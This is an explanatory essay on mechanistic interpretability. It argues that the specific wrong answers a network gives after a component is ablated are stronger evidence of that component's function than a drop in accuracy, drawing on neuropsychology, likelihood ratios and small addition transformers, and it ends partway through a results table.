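# Error signatures after ablation as evidence of what a model component does

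## Ablation, brain lesions and kinds of error

Ablation is a way of finding out what one part of a neural network does. Researchers remove the part, run the network and look at what changes. Some call this a lesion, after the study of patients with brain injuries. Ablation is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks.

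The simplest result of an ablation is a drop in accuracy. The drop shows that the removed part mattered but not what it contributed, because a network can get worse at a task for many reasons. The wrong answers are often more informative. For example, if a network that adds numbers gives sums exactly ten too low after losing a part, the obvious explanation is a missing carry. Errors of random size would not suggest such a specific cause. A pattern of mistakes that suggests what the removed part did is called an error signature.

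### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer's parts in a way that suits ablation well. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each token position then has a running vector, the residual stream. Each later part of the model reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus whatever the earlier layers have added.

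Attention heads and MLP layers add information to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each token so far, gathers information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or "feed-forward") layer comes after the heads and passes the vector at each position separately through a large set of neurons. Finally, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

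Leaving out some rescaling, the whole model fits on one line:

logits = U × (e + a₁ + a₂ + … + m₁ + m₂ + …)

Here e is the embedding, each a is the output of one attention head, each m is the output of one MLP layer, and U is the unembedding. Ablating a head means replacing its term, usually with zero or the head's average output, and continuing the run. The same method applies to any component, meaning any part that researchers can remove separately, including a single neuron, a direction in the stream or a weight matrix.

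Removing a₁ can also change other terms in the sum, because later heads and MLP layers read the stream and now compute their terms from a different input. The final answer then reflects both the missing term and any changes in the later ones.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads to study induction heads. If a text has contained A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head looks back to the earlier occurrence and raises the logit of B. To gauge how much a model learns from what it has already read, they measured how much better it predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When they ablated the induction heads of small models, this gain shrank greatly, and in small models without MLP layers almost all of it came from those heads. This is strong evidence that the heads matter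 for the gain, but the change in score doesn't show which tokens the ablated models predicted instead.

### The patient who read CANARY as "parrot"

Olsson and her co-authors likened their indirect approach to that of a neuroscientist who studies, among other things, patients with an injury to one part of the brain. Neurologists learned early to pay attention to the mistakes such patients make. In 1878 John Hughlings Jackson pointed out that a patient who says "chair" for "table" has lost the right word but can still produce the name of a piece of furniture.

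In the best-known case of this sort, a twenty-year-old soldier known as G.R. fell from a lorry in 1944, and a bullet from his own gun passed through his left temporal and parietal cortex. Two decades later he scored at least average on non-verbal tests and could repeat spoken words without error, but his reading was impaired. For *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Paralexia*, Marshall and Newcombe (1966) showed him about two thousand printed words, one at a time, and recorded his answers. Before this test, he had already read CANARY as "parrot", ANTIQUE as "vase" and GNOME as "pixie".

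G.R. read 45% of nouns correctly, 16% of adjectives and 6% of verbs. These scores show that his reading was badly damaged, more so for verbs than for nouns, but not what he still understood of the words he misread. Marshall and Newcombe then sorted his mistakes. Of 169 wrong responses to nouns, 69% were related in meaning to the printed word, while only 9.5% were purely visual confusions, such as reading NEXT as "exit". To read CANARY as "parrot", which neither looks nor sounds like it, G.R. must have understood much of the printed word's meaning but been unable to retrieve its sound or spelling.

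Two simpler explanations of G.R.'s errors had to be ruled out first. He did not seem to have misunderstood the task and been free-associating, because people who free-associate very often produce opposites and he never did. He would also remark "not quite right" after a mistake. Nor was he unable to pronounce the words he missed, since he read THUNDER as "storm" and STORM as "thunder", so he could say both words.

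The case was important because the leading theory of reading ruled out these errors, whereas a low reading score would have surprised no one. Davies (2010) recounts in *Double Dissociation* that psychologists then held that a reader must turn print into sound before reaching the meaning. On that view, nobody could get from CANARY to "parrot" without first turning the print into the sound of "canary". When Newcombe first described the errors, Marshall responded that they were impossible and that she must be mistaken.

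G.R.'s errors are better evidence of what he had kept than of exactly where his reading failed. Marshall and Newcombe thought that he retrieved a word's mental dictionary entry but failed to encode all of it as speech. On their account, he read BUSH as "tree" because he encoded "plant" and "with branches" but not the finer detail. Davies emphasises a different failure, the loss of the ability to convert letters into sounds without going through meaning. G.R.'s response to a given word could also change, so the regularity in the kind of error he made was visible only across many words. When he saw a hundred of his misread words again a week later, he read 18% correctly, made the same substitution for 37% and produced a new meaning-related substitution for 27%.

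Interpreting errors this way also relies on what neuropsychologists call the subtractivity assumption, that damage can remove parts of a system but cannot add new ones. The brain of a patient tested twenty years after an injury may have slowly reorganised. A network with fixed weights does no relearning between the ablation and the test, but removing a part can put the rest of the model into states unlike any that occurred in training. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this problem for its own lesions.

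### Three grades of result

In this invented example, the conclusion depends heavily on how one reads the results. A small network adds pairs of two-digit numbers, and a researcher tests it on 200 sums, half of which need a carry from the units column to the tens column. The researcher then ablates three components, P, Q and R, one at a time.

| Component removed | Correct, of 200 | Correct without a carry, of 100 | Correct with a carry, of 100 | Answers to 27+35, 48+16, 59+23 |
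|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 99 | 99 | 62, 64, 82 |
| P | 100 | 50 | 50 | 17, 64, 30 |
| Q | 100 | 99 | 1 | 91, 60, 18 |
| R | 100 | 99 | 1 | 52, 54, 72 |

The network still gets half its sums right after losing any one of the three components, so they are equally important by accuracy alone. Finding only that performance falls is the lowest grade of result.

Separating the sums that need a carry from those that don't distinguishes P from Q and R. Removing P lowers performance on both groups alike, whereas removing Q or R ruins performance only on the sums that need a carry. Such a loss, confined to some inputs, is a selective deficit. It shows which inputs fail, and a researcher who stopped here might well report that Q and R both "do carrying".

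Removing Q and removing R differ only in the wrong answers they produce. Without Q, the errors are scattered, so Q could be doing any of the many things that sums with a carry require. Without R, every answer is exactly ten short, as it would be if the model added both columns correctly but left out the carry. This suggests that removing R disrupts the carry, while the rest of the procedure has evidently survived, much as meaning survived in G.R.

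### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists call a selective deficit a dissociation, or a single dissociation when only one lesion is involved, and they have long distrusted it as evidence. In a 1955 paper that Davies quotes at length, Hans-Lukas Teuber started from the finding that damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if the same patients could still tell things apart by touch, he argued, this would not show that the temporal lobes serve sight in particular. Both abilities might depend on the same tissue, with sight merely the more vulnerable. He called this possibility "hierarchy of function".

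A lesion can impair one task and spare another simply because the first is harder. Karl Lashley's rats had serious trouble running a complex maze after losing more than 15% of their cortex, wherever the damage was, but they could run a simpler maze even with half the cortex destroyed. A 30% lesion would therefore impair the first task and spare the second, even though there is no "complex maze area". Similarly, Tim Shallice points out that a patient who can read common words but not rare ones has not necessarily lost a system for rare words, because rare words are harder. The same doubt applies to Q in the adding network, because sums with a carry are harder than sums without one.

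Teuber's remedy was to look for the reverse pattern as well. In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs task A and spares task B, while a lesion somewhere else impairs B and spares A. If sight were simply the more fragile ability, damage elsewhere should not abolish touch and leave sight intact. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) credit Teuber with the first clear operational definition but trace the principle back to the French physician Bouillaud in 1825. Teuber thought conclusive proof required a double dissociation, but later writers have rejected that claim as too strong.

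Two well-known patients in memory research had opposite deficits. After surgery on both temporal lobes, H.M. could repeat a string of digits normally but could not store memories of new events. K.F., who had damage to the left parietal lobe, was very poor at repeating digits but learned new material normally.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found something similar in language models, with G.R. explicitly in mind. They separated induction heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy whole words by their meaning. In Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, ablating the token-copying heads destroyed copying of nonsense strings but spared translation. Ablating the meaning-copying heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but spared verbatim copying. The results were less clear for Pythia-6.9b, one of the three other models. Models without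 their token-copying heads also began to paraphrase sentences they should have repeated.

A double dissociation is not always possible. Sums with a carry need everything that carry-free sums need, plus the carry. Unless the network handles the two groups by separate mechanisms, no ablation should ruin carry-free sums and spare those with a carry, however specialised R may be. The pattern of wrong answers may then be the best behavioural evidence available. It is also a different kind of evidence, because a dissociation, single or double, shows which tasks the network fails but not what it outputs when it fails.

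### What a signature has to differ from

An error signature is a pattern of wrong outputs after an ablation that differs from both the intact model's errors and the errors that follow comparable ablations elsewhere. Its opposite is diffuse loss, a general decline whose errors form no pattern that would identify the missing function. P in the table is an example.

The definition includes both comparisons because a striking pattern can be uninformative without them. If the intact adding network's answers were also ten short on the two sums in 200 that it gets wrong, dropping the carry would be its usual error, and removing R might only have made an existing weakness worse. If removing almost any component of R's size gave answers ten short, the pattern would show only that the network had been damaged.

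Teuber noticed this second problem in brains. He suggested that any cortical lesion big enough to produce symptoms might have a double effect, one part depending on its location and the other perhaps on its size. To separate the two, researchers use a matched control. They ablate other components of the same number, type or depth, or ones whose removal lowers accuracy by as much, to see what errors ordinary damage produces. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) includes a control of this kind. Disturbing components linked to two forms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, produced more systematic and more aphasia-like failures than disturbing the same number of randomly chosen components.

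Roll and his co-authors used more closely matched comparisons. They zeroed weights in five models of about a billion parameters each and scored the resulting text for 21 clinical symptoms, such as wandering off topic or getting stuck in repetition. They compared attention lesions with MLP lesions only within the same model, at the same layer and at the same severity. The overall symptom rates were similar, with at least one symptom in 56.8% of responses after attention lesions and 59.4% after MLP lesions, but the mix of symptoms differed. MLP lesions made the text more vague, formulaic and off-topic, while attention lesions did more harm to fluency and to the sound-form of words. The difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions with similar total numbers of symptoms, so it was not just due to one kind of lesion doing more harm.

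The difference was not large, however, and the evidence for differences among the individual weight matrices within attention, or within the MLP layers, was weaker. A mix of symptoms is also much coarser evidence than a specific error, such as a sum that is ten too low.

Studies disagree on whether the errors of lesioned models resemble those of human patients. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that lesions can produce all seven of the response types that clinicians record when patients name pictures, with different types appearing in different ranges of lesion settings. Roll and his co-authors scored people and models on the same symptoms and found largely different distributions. An error that no patient has ever made can still be a signature of what a component does, provided that the intact model does not make it and matched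 ablations do not produce it.

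## Why a predicted mistake is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy

A result supports one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the support is. This principle, the law of likelihood, explains most of why a predicted mistake is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy.

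Suppose a researcher suspects that one component of a network that adds numbers supplies the carry. If that is right, ablating the component has a 95% chance of causing a clear fall in accuracy. The main rival hypothesis, that the component does something else addition needs, gives a clear fall a 90% chance. When accuracy falls, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the researcher has learned almost nothing about which hypothesis is right. The fall does count against the idea that the component has nothing to do with addition. If that idea gave a fall only a 5% chance, the likelihood ratio between the carry hypothesis and it would be 19. But a component can matter to addition in countless ways, and ablation should lower accuracy in nearly all of these cases while producing sums exactly ten too low in very few.

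### What accuracy fails to distinguish

The same problem arises in large language models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and Boolean logic, in five models. A circuit is a small set of components that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. For most tasks, zeroing the circuit's attention heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random set with the same number of each. But zeroing another task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much. The difference between a task's own circuit and another task's averaged 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. A fall in addition accuracy alone therefore could not show whether the ablated circuit was the one for addition.

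Even a loss confined to one kind of task can suggest the wrong function. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ablated five attention heads in a Qwen model with about seven billion parameters. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.875 on sums with clock times and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Quirke tested whether these heads select the operation, addition or subtraction, as this pattern suggests, by copying the leading head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would have given by 1.209. But an activation from another subtraction question raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying general context rather than an instruction to add.

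A small fall in accuracy can also mislead. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a variable from a model's internal state, and then delete the direction the probe found. Even if accuracy barely changes, the model may still use the variable. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that a newly trained probe can still recover it from the remaining directions. A large fall isn't conclusive either, because deleting arbitrary directions also lowers accuracy.

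### Ten wrong digits

Wrong answers can be much more informative than a fall in accuracy, as an invented example shows. After an ablation, a network that adds numbers gets the tens digit wrong in ten sums that need a carry. Nine of the wrong digits are one too low (counting a 9 in place of a 0), and the other is off by more than one. Each wrong digit could have taken any of nine values.

Three hypotheses could explain these errors. If the ablation removed the carry, a wrong digit is one too low with probability 0.9, and the other eight wrong values share the remaining 0.1. If the damage is uniform, all nine wrong values are equally likely. If the damage causes near misses, a wrong digit is one too low or one too high with probability 0.45 each, and the other seven values share the remaining 0.1.

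| Hypothesis | Probability of each "one too low" | Probability of the odd digit out | Probability of all ten errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing carry | 0.9 | 0.0125 | 0.0048 |
| Uniform damage | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.00000000029 |
| Near misses | 0.45 | 0.0143 | 0.000011 |

The last column is the product of nine factors from the second column and one from the third. Each digit that is one too low is 8.1 times as likely under a missing carry as under uniform damage (0.9 against 1/9). The remaining digit is evidence against a missing carry, with a factor of 0.1125. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8.1⁹ × 0.1125, or about 17 million.

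If the rival hypothesis is near misses, each of the nine digits that are one too low contributes a factor of only 2, and the remaining digit contributes 0.875, so the ratio is 2⁹ × 0.875 = 448. The same errors are now almost 38,000 times weaker as evidence because this rival predicts them better. Near misses are a plausible rival, since a network that represents neighbouring digits in similar ways might well confuse them when damaged. Another hypothesis could give these errors the same probabilities as the missing carry does, such as damage that lowers every tens digit by one whether or not the sum needs a carry. The ratio would then be 1 however many of these errors the researcher collected, and only sums without a carry could distinguish the two hypotheses.

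By Bayes' theorem, the odds after a result equal the odds before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A researcher who had thought near misses a hundred times more probable than a missing carry should now favour the missing carry by about 4.5 to 1, which is still far from certainty.

The probabilities in the table are also assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, likelihood ratios are a pure, objective measure of support only when the likelihoods themselves are objective. A researcher can at least measure the probabilities for ordinary damage by ablating matched controls and counting how often each wrong digit appears.

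### When errors come in groups

Multiplying the ten probabilities assumes that the errors are independent under each hypothesis. That is, if the hypothesis is true, getting one sum wrong by one does not change the probability of the same mistake on the next. This assumption can easily fail. The test may include near-copies of the same sum, such as 27+35 and 35+27, on which the network is bound to make the same mistake. Or all nine sums may have 7 as the correct tens digit, and the damaged network may simply tend to answer 6.

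Suppose the nine digits that are one too low come from three groups of three near-identical sums, and the network always makes the same error throughout a group. Then there are only three independent observations. The ratio against uniform damage falls from 17 million to 8.1³ × 0.1125, or about 60, and the ratio against near misses falls from 448 to 7. If all nine sums are near-copies of each other, the ratio against uniform damage is 0.91, so the evidence slightly favours uniform damage. The researcher needs sums with different digits and different right answers, because more sums of the same sort would not help.

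### Patterns named before and after

One could also hypothesize that this ablation makes the network give exactly those ten wrong digits on exactly those ten sums. This hypothesis gives the errors a probability of 1, about 206 times their probability under the missing-carry hypothesis. The likelihood ratio alone therefore favors it, although nobody would take it seriously.

*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) discusses the same difficulty with playing cards. Suppose you shuffle a deck and turn over the ace of diamonds. That was certain if the deck was a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds, but had a 1 in 52 chance if the deck was normal, so the card favours the trick deck by 52 to 1. Any other card would have favoured some other trick deck just as strongly. The statistician Richard Royall replied that this objection confuses evidence with belief. He held that the card is strong evidence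 for the trick deck, but not strong enough to outweigh how improbable such a deck was beforehand.

Royall's reply is right, but a researcher who looks through wrong answers for a pattern rarely knows how improbable that pattern was. It helps to count the patterns that would have seemed just as impressive. Suppose ablation always makes every wrong digit equally likely, and a researcher ablates 100 components and collects ten wrong digits from each. A component counts as having a signature if at least five of its ten errors are off by the same amount. If the researcher named "one too low" in advance, each component has about a 0.26% chance of showing that signature by luck, and probably none will. If any of the nine possible amounts counts, the chance rises to about 2.4%, and the researcher should expect two or three false signatures.

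A pattern noticed afterwards can still be evidence, but it has to be much more regular than one that was predicted. Even in a search of 1,000 components, there is only about a 1 in 4,800 chance that nine out of ten errors in at least one component would be off by the same amount by luck.

Philosophers disagree about whether prediction has any value of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell argued that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis somebody proposes before seeing the data usually has other grounds, which make it more credible. His argument fits the adding network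 quite well. A researcher thinks of the carry beforehand because column addition needs one, and that reason would be just as good if the researcher had seen the errors first.

But even on Keynes's view, a hypothesis built to fit the errors usually has a flaw, which may be that it was adjustable. Suppose the hypothesis was only that the ablation shifts the digit by some fixed amount, and the researcher read off the amount from the results. If all nine amounts were equally plausible beforehand, this hypothesis spreads its probability over nine possible outcomes. The results therefore favor the missing-carry hypothesis, which allowed only one outcome, by about 9 to 1. The philosopher Colin Howson made a similar argument against giving prediction special credit, since the comparison depends on prior probabilities and not on whether the hypothesis or the results came first.

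Deborah Mayo's account of severe tests explains why the search matters. A hypothesis has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed that test had it been false. Her example of a test that isn't severe is a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. By this standard, a fall in accuracy is hardly a test of the carry hypothesis, because accuracy would probably have fallen whatever the component did.

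In Patrick Maher's coin-tossing example, one person watches 99 tosses that seem random, recites them and predicts the hundredth. Another correctly predicts all 99 beforehand and then predicts the hundredth. The second person seems obviously more trustworthy. Marc Lange pointed out that this advantage nearly disappears if the tosses alternate between heads and tails, because then anybody can see the pattern. Sums that are nearly always ten too low are like the alternating tosses. Errors that follow a rule such as "two too high after an odd digit and one too low after an even one, unless the first number is over fifty" are more like the random tosses, and fitting such a rule to them afterwards shows little.

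New predictions are easy to test on a network. A researcher who notices a pattern in the errors on one set of sums can write down the rule, repeat the ablation on fresh sums and check whether the rule still holds. The hypothesis that the network will give exactly those ten wrong digits can't be tested on new sums, because it implies nothing about an eleventh.

### Inference to the best explanation

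A likelihood ratio, however large, compares only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Davies argues that this is normal in neuropsychology and in science generally. On Davies's account, the argument from a double dissociation to separate mental modules is an inference to the best explanation, so other explanations always remain possible. Neuropsychologists have no special rule of inference that leads straight from one to the other, though many people believed they did.

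Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Davies divides this kind of inference into two stages. Researchers first draw up a shortlist of plausible explanations, then choose among them by considering how probable each one is and how much understanding it would provide if it were true. For a long time, separate modules were often the only explanation on the shortlist for a double dissociation, so researchers had little to choose from. Neural network models added other explanations, since some of them show double dissociations without having matching modules. Davies considers this their main contribution, rather than the refutation of a rule of logic that neuropsychologists had relied on.

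Davies also uses a simple calculation to show how patients' deficits can favour one theory over another. He imagines a brain with only two locations and asks whether one route produces the past tense of all verbs, or whether regular and irregular verbs have separate routes. He supposes that, with a single route, the probability of finding two patients with opposite deficits is 0.001. With two routes, he gives equal chances to two arrangements. If both routes are spread over the whole brain, the probability is again 0.001. If each route has its own location, the probability is 0.1 when the patients' injuries are in different places and zero when they are in the same place.

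If nobody knows where the injuries are, the two-route theory gives the opposite deficits a probability of 0.0255 overall, so the deficits favour that theory by 25.5 to 1. If scans show that the injuries are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5 to 1. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the location of damage can be evidence about how a system works, and a researcher who ablates a network always knows that location.

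Networks can also provide the kind of probabilities that Davies had to invent for his imaginary brain. Kim Plunkett and a colleague made 13,720 random lesions in copies of one trained network that had a single route for all verbs. From their results, Davies estimates that a double dissociation between regular and irregular verbs had a probability of about 1.3 in a million. That figure alone isn't evidence for two routes, because double dissociations might be just as rare in a network with two routes. One would have to lesion such a network in the same way and compare the probabilities. Even if double dissociations were much more likely with two routes, observing one might not outweigh other strong evidence for a single route.

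An error signature can fit several explanations of what the ablated component did. Sums that are ten too low suggest a missing carry, but the component might have computed the carry, relayed it or helped a later component use it. The network may also have other ways of carrying. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a set of components "the" mechanism for a behaviour just because intervening on them changes the behaviour, since other pathways might do the same job.

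### Size effects and resource artefacts

Two rival explanations are almost always worth considering. One is that the amount of damage matters and its location does not. Lashley found effects of both location and amount in his rats. They lost the ability to tell light from dark only after damage to the area striata, the main visual region of the cortex. Destroying that area also made them lose a maze habit, but so did destroying any other area of equal size. Someone who had damaged only the area striata would have seen both abilities disappear, and could not have known that the first depended on that area and the second on the total amount of cortex.

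The other rival explanation, which Shallice raised about rare words, is that one task is simply harder than another. He called the resulting patterns resource artefacts, because damage leaves a system with fewer resources and the harder task usually runs short of them first.

A resource artefact can even look like a double dissociation. Suppose two imaginary patients have damage to the same system. Anna has lost 30% of its capacity and scores 95% on naming and 70% on spelling. Ben has lost 80% and scores 10% on naming and 20% on spelling. Anna names better than she spells and Ben spells better than he names, so they seem to have opposite deficits. But a single system can explain both patients if naming stays accurate under mild damage and then drops sharply, while spelling declines steadily. Shallice's solution was to compare the patients with each other on each task. Anna scores higher than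 Ben on both, so there is no real reversal. If Ben had scored higher than Anna on spelling, a single system of this kind could not have explained it.

This solution assumes that more damage never improves performance. *Beyond Existence*, by Kadlec and van Rooij, examines the role of similar assumptions in interpreting a reversed association, a pattern in which scores on two tasks move together between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another. The pattern rules out a single underlying process only if each task's score always changes in one direction as the process becomes more efficient. Without that assumption, it rules out none of the seven models the paper compares. Neuropsychologists mostly have to accept the assumption without testing it, but a researcher studying a network can test it by ablating a component by degrees and plotting the scores.

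Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, reached a bleaker conclusion. He imagined a mind with two inputs and two outputs, and so four abilities, such as hearing or reading a word and then saying or writing it. If all four abilities pass through one central module and any injury to the module destroys them all, no patient should lose just one ability and keep the other three. Such a patient would be evidence for a different architecture. But if the module can be partly damaged and one ability demands the most of it, that ability can fail alone, and the two architectures become impossible to tell apart. Glymour concluded that identifying modules from such deficits is hopeless without good independent knowledge of how demanding each task is.

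The wrong answers help here, because a difference in difficulty explains which sums fail, but not why the answers are exactly ten too low. The problem doesn't go away entirely, because carrying might be the most fragile step, so that a network short of resources would drop the carry and get everything else right. We could then tell from the error that carrying had failed, but only matched controls could show whether the ablated component performs it.

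### Three assumptions and the frozen network

Neuropsychologists also rely on general assumptions about brains, which Alfonso Caramazza and Max Coltheart set out. One is subtractivity, which Caramazza called transparency. They also named modularity, the assumption that the mind consists of somewhat independent parts, and universality, the assumption that all healthy people have the same basic arrangement of parts. A frozen network, one whose weights no longer change, satisfies some of these assumptions better than a brain does.

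The assumption of universality, that people read in the same way before injury, matters less for a single network. Nobody had tested G.R.'s reading before his injury, so Marshall and Newcombe had to assume that he had once read like other people. Some researchers using neural network models have explained differences between patients by supposing that the patients had relied on different reading routes before their injuries, which Coltheart called circular. A researcher studying a network can run the intact version on the same inputs. Caramazza also warned against averaging patients' scores, because no two injuries are the same, but a researcher can make the same ablation in a network thousands of times and know precisely what it removed.

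Generalising to other networks requires the assumption again. Quirke trained a small transformer on addition and subtraction from three random starting points. Only one of the three resulting networks formed a compact internal state that could override which operation it performed. The architecture and task were the same each time, so even closely related networks may differ in the feature a researcher is studying. In Davies's imaginary brain, if the two routes are as likely to have swapped places between the patients as to have stayed put, learning that the injuries are in different places adds no evidence, and the ratio stays at 25.5.

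Subtractivity, the assumption that damage adds no new parts, is safer in a frozen network because the network does not relearn. But later components still respond to the change within the same run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that an ablation shows a feature to be necessary only under the conditions tested, because another feature might compensate on different inputs. Such compensation need not violate subtractivity. Davies notes that a workaround built from intact parts adds nothing new to the system. It can still hide the function the researcher is looking for. Ablation can also create unfamiliar internal states, called off-distribution activations, and the errors that follow may have little to do with the missing part.

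Modularity is the most doubtful of the three. *Beyond modular and non-modular states* points out that even neuropsychologists have no agreed definition of a module. Coltheart accepted that a mind could have separate functions without separate locations in the brain. Almost any injury would then damage every function, and studying patients would not help to tell the functions apart. Networks may have a similar problem, because attention heads and MLP blocks are units of engineering and need not each have a separate function. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of these large units shared most of their components, whether or not the tasks were related. MLP blocks made up only about 4% of the components in one Llama model but as much as 41% of a circuit.

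Smaller units bring a different problem, because the units involved in a task can change from one example to the next. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons, ablating a task's own circuit damaged performance on that task far more than ablating another task's circuit did. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for the larger units. Ablating a few neurons may therefore remove a function on some inputs and leave it untouched on others, whereas ablating a whole block may disturb many functions at once.

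## Deriving the expected error from a proposed mechanism

To predict an error, a researcher must work out what the network will output once one step of its procedure is removed. This can be done by hand for addition, which is one reason the clearest examples come from small networks trained to add.

### From an algorithm to a wrong answer

The researcher first writes the proposed algorithm as separate steps. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) divides column addition into four steps: add the digits in each column, find which columns sum to ten or more, identify which columns should receive a carry, and add one to those columns. For 347 + 215, the column sums are 5, 5 and 12. Only the units column reaches ten, so the tens column receives a carry and the answer is 562.

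Next, the researcher assigns one of the steps to a component, usually based on other evidence. For example, an attention head that gathers information from the column to the right of the digit the model is producing is a natural candidate for working out carries. Suppose the evidence suggests that an MLP layer adds the carried one.

The researcher then has to say what the rest of the network will do without that step. Suppose the component adds the carry, and everything else continues as before. The network still computes that the tens column should receive a carry but never adds it, so 347 + 215 comes out as 552 instead of 562. Suppose instead that the component computes which columns should receive a carry. The part that adds the carries still runs, but without that information it might add none, which again gives 552, or add one to both the tens and the hundreds, which gives 662. "This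 component handles carrying" is therefore too vague to predict an error.

The researcher can then compute the expected wrong answer for each class of input, under both the proposed mechanism and rival accounts. The table covers the five ways carries can occur when two three-digit numbers have a three-digit sum.

| Columns due a carry | Sum | Right answer | Carry never added | Carry always added | Tens and hundreds always one too low |
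|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 312 + 245 | 557 | 557 | 667 | 447 |
| Tens | 347 + 215 | 562 | 552 | 662 | 452 |
| Hundreds | 371 + 254 | 625 | 525 | 635 | 515 |
| Both | 378 + 256 | 634 | 524 | 634 | 524 |
| Both, in a chain | 347 + 258 | 605 | 595 | 605 | 595 |

In the last row the tens digits sum to nine, so that column reaches ten only because of the carry from the units.

If the network never adds the carry, it should still get 312 + 245 right, along with the units digit of every sum. The prediction should specify these correct answers in advance, as well as the wrong ones. They also help distinguish between rival mechanisms. A missing carry and a general lowering of both digits would produce the same answers to the last two sums but different answers to 312 + 245.

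The chain can also help show whether a network works out carries in sequence or in parallel. If the ablated component adds the carry only to the tens column, a network that works from right to left, as people do on paper, would leave the tens column at nine, pass nothing to the hundreds and answer 595. A network that works out every column's carry in parallel would still add one to the hundreds and answer 695. Some networks may not have a carrying step to remove, since *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that the language model GPT-J adds with the help of periodic components.

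### Ablation in causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, put much of this procedure into formal terms. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model, with a few variables that people can understand, is a faithful summary of a complicated one such as a neural network. To describe an ablation, the simple model needs only three variables: the input X, the output Y, and a switch Z that is 0 when the network is intact and 1 when the component is gone. The researcher also specifies a degraded behaviour, a function A that gives an output for every input the ablation should affect. The output is then

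Y = A(X) if Z = 1 and A covers X; otherwise, Y = the intact network's answer to X.

If the ablation removes the carry, the predicted wrong answers are 552 for 347 + 215 and 525 for 371 + 254. The sum 312 + 245 needs no carry, so the ablated network must answer it exactly as before. The simple model is an exact abstraction of the ablation only if the network gives all the predicted wrong answers and leaves all its other answers unchanged.

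Geiger and colleagues give a less specific example of degraded behaviour. They suggest that ablating the concept "dog" should make a model caption pictures of dogs inaccurately. This describes a selective deficit, since many different captions would be inaccurate. Describing an error signature requires specifying which wrong caption the model would produce.

Few ablations would match such a function on every input. Geiger and colleagues therefore also define approximate abstraction, in which the researcher chooses how to compare outputs, which inputs to test and how to summarise the results. The simplest choice is to measure the share of inputs on which the ablated network gives exactly the predicted answer.

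They also caution that ablation studies can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how. The three-variable model has no variable for the carry, only a switch for whether the component is present. Specifying A precisely does narrow the possibilities, because few algorithms would give 552, 525 and 595 for those sums after losing one step. But two mechanisms that produce the same wrong answers fit equally well.

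### Removing the part that adds the carry

Kruthoff trained small transformers to add two numbers whose sum was below 1,000. Each digit was one token, and the model produced the three digits of the answer in parallel, at three equals signs at the end of the input. The six main models each had two layers, with two attention heads per layer, and started from different random weights. All six reached perfect accuracy, so the intact models made no errors that could be mistaken for effects of ablation.

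Kruthoff had evidence besides the ablations for what each part did. In the first layer, attention brought together the two digits of each column. After that layer, the model's internal states grouped by whether a column summed to ten or more. In the second layer, a head brought in information from the column to the right, and the states then separated by whether a carry was due. After the final MLP, they grouped by the digit of the answer instead, as one would expect if the MLP had added the carry.

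Kruthoff then zeroed the output of the final MLP and measured the accuracy of each digit in each of the five classes of sum. To test whether the wrong digits were only missing a carry, Kruthoff added one to each and scored them again. This kind of correction test applies the supposedly missing operation to the ablated model's outputs and counts how many become right. The table gives averages over the six runs, with the accuracy after adding one in brackets where a carry was due. It also includes results from ablating an attention head that Kruthoff called the decision head.

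| Columns due a carry | No final MLP: hundreds | No final MLP: tens | No decision head: hundreds | No decision head: tens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Tens | 0.89 | 0.10 (0.90) | 0.58 | 1.00 |
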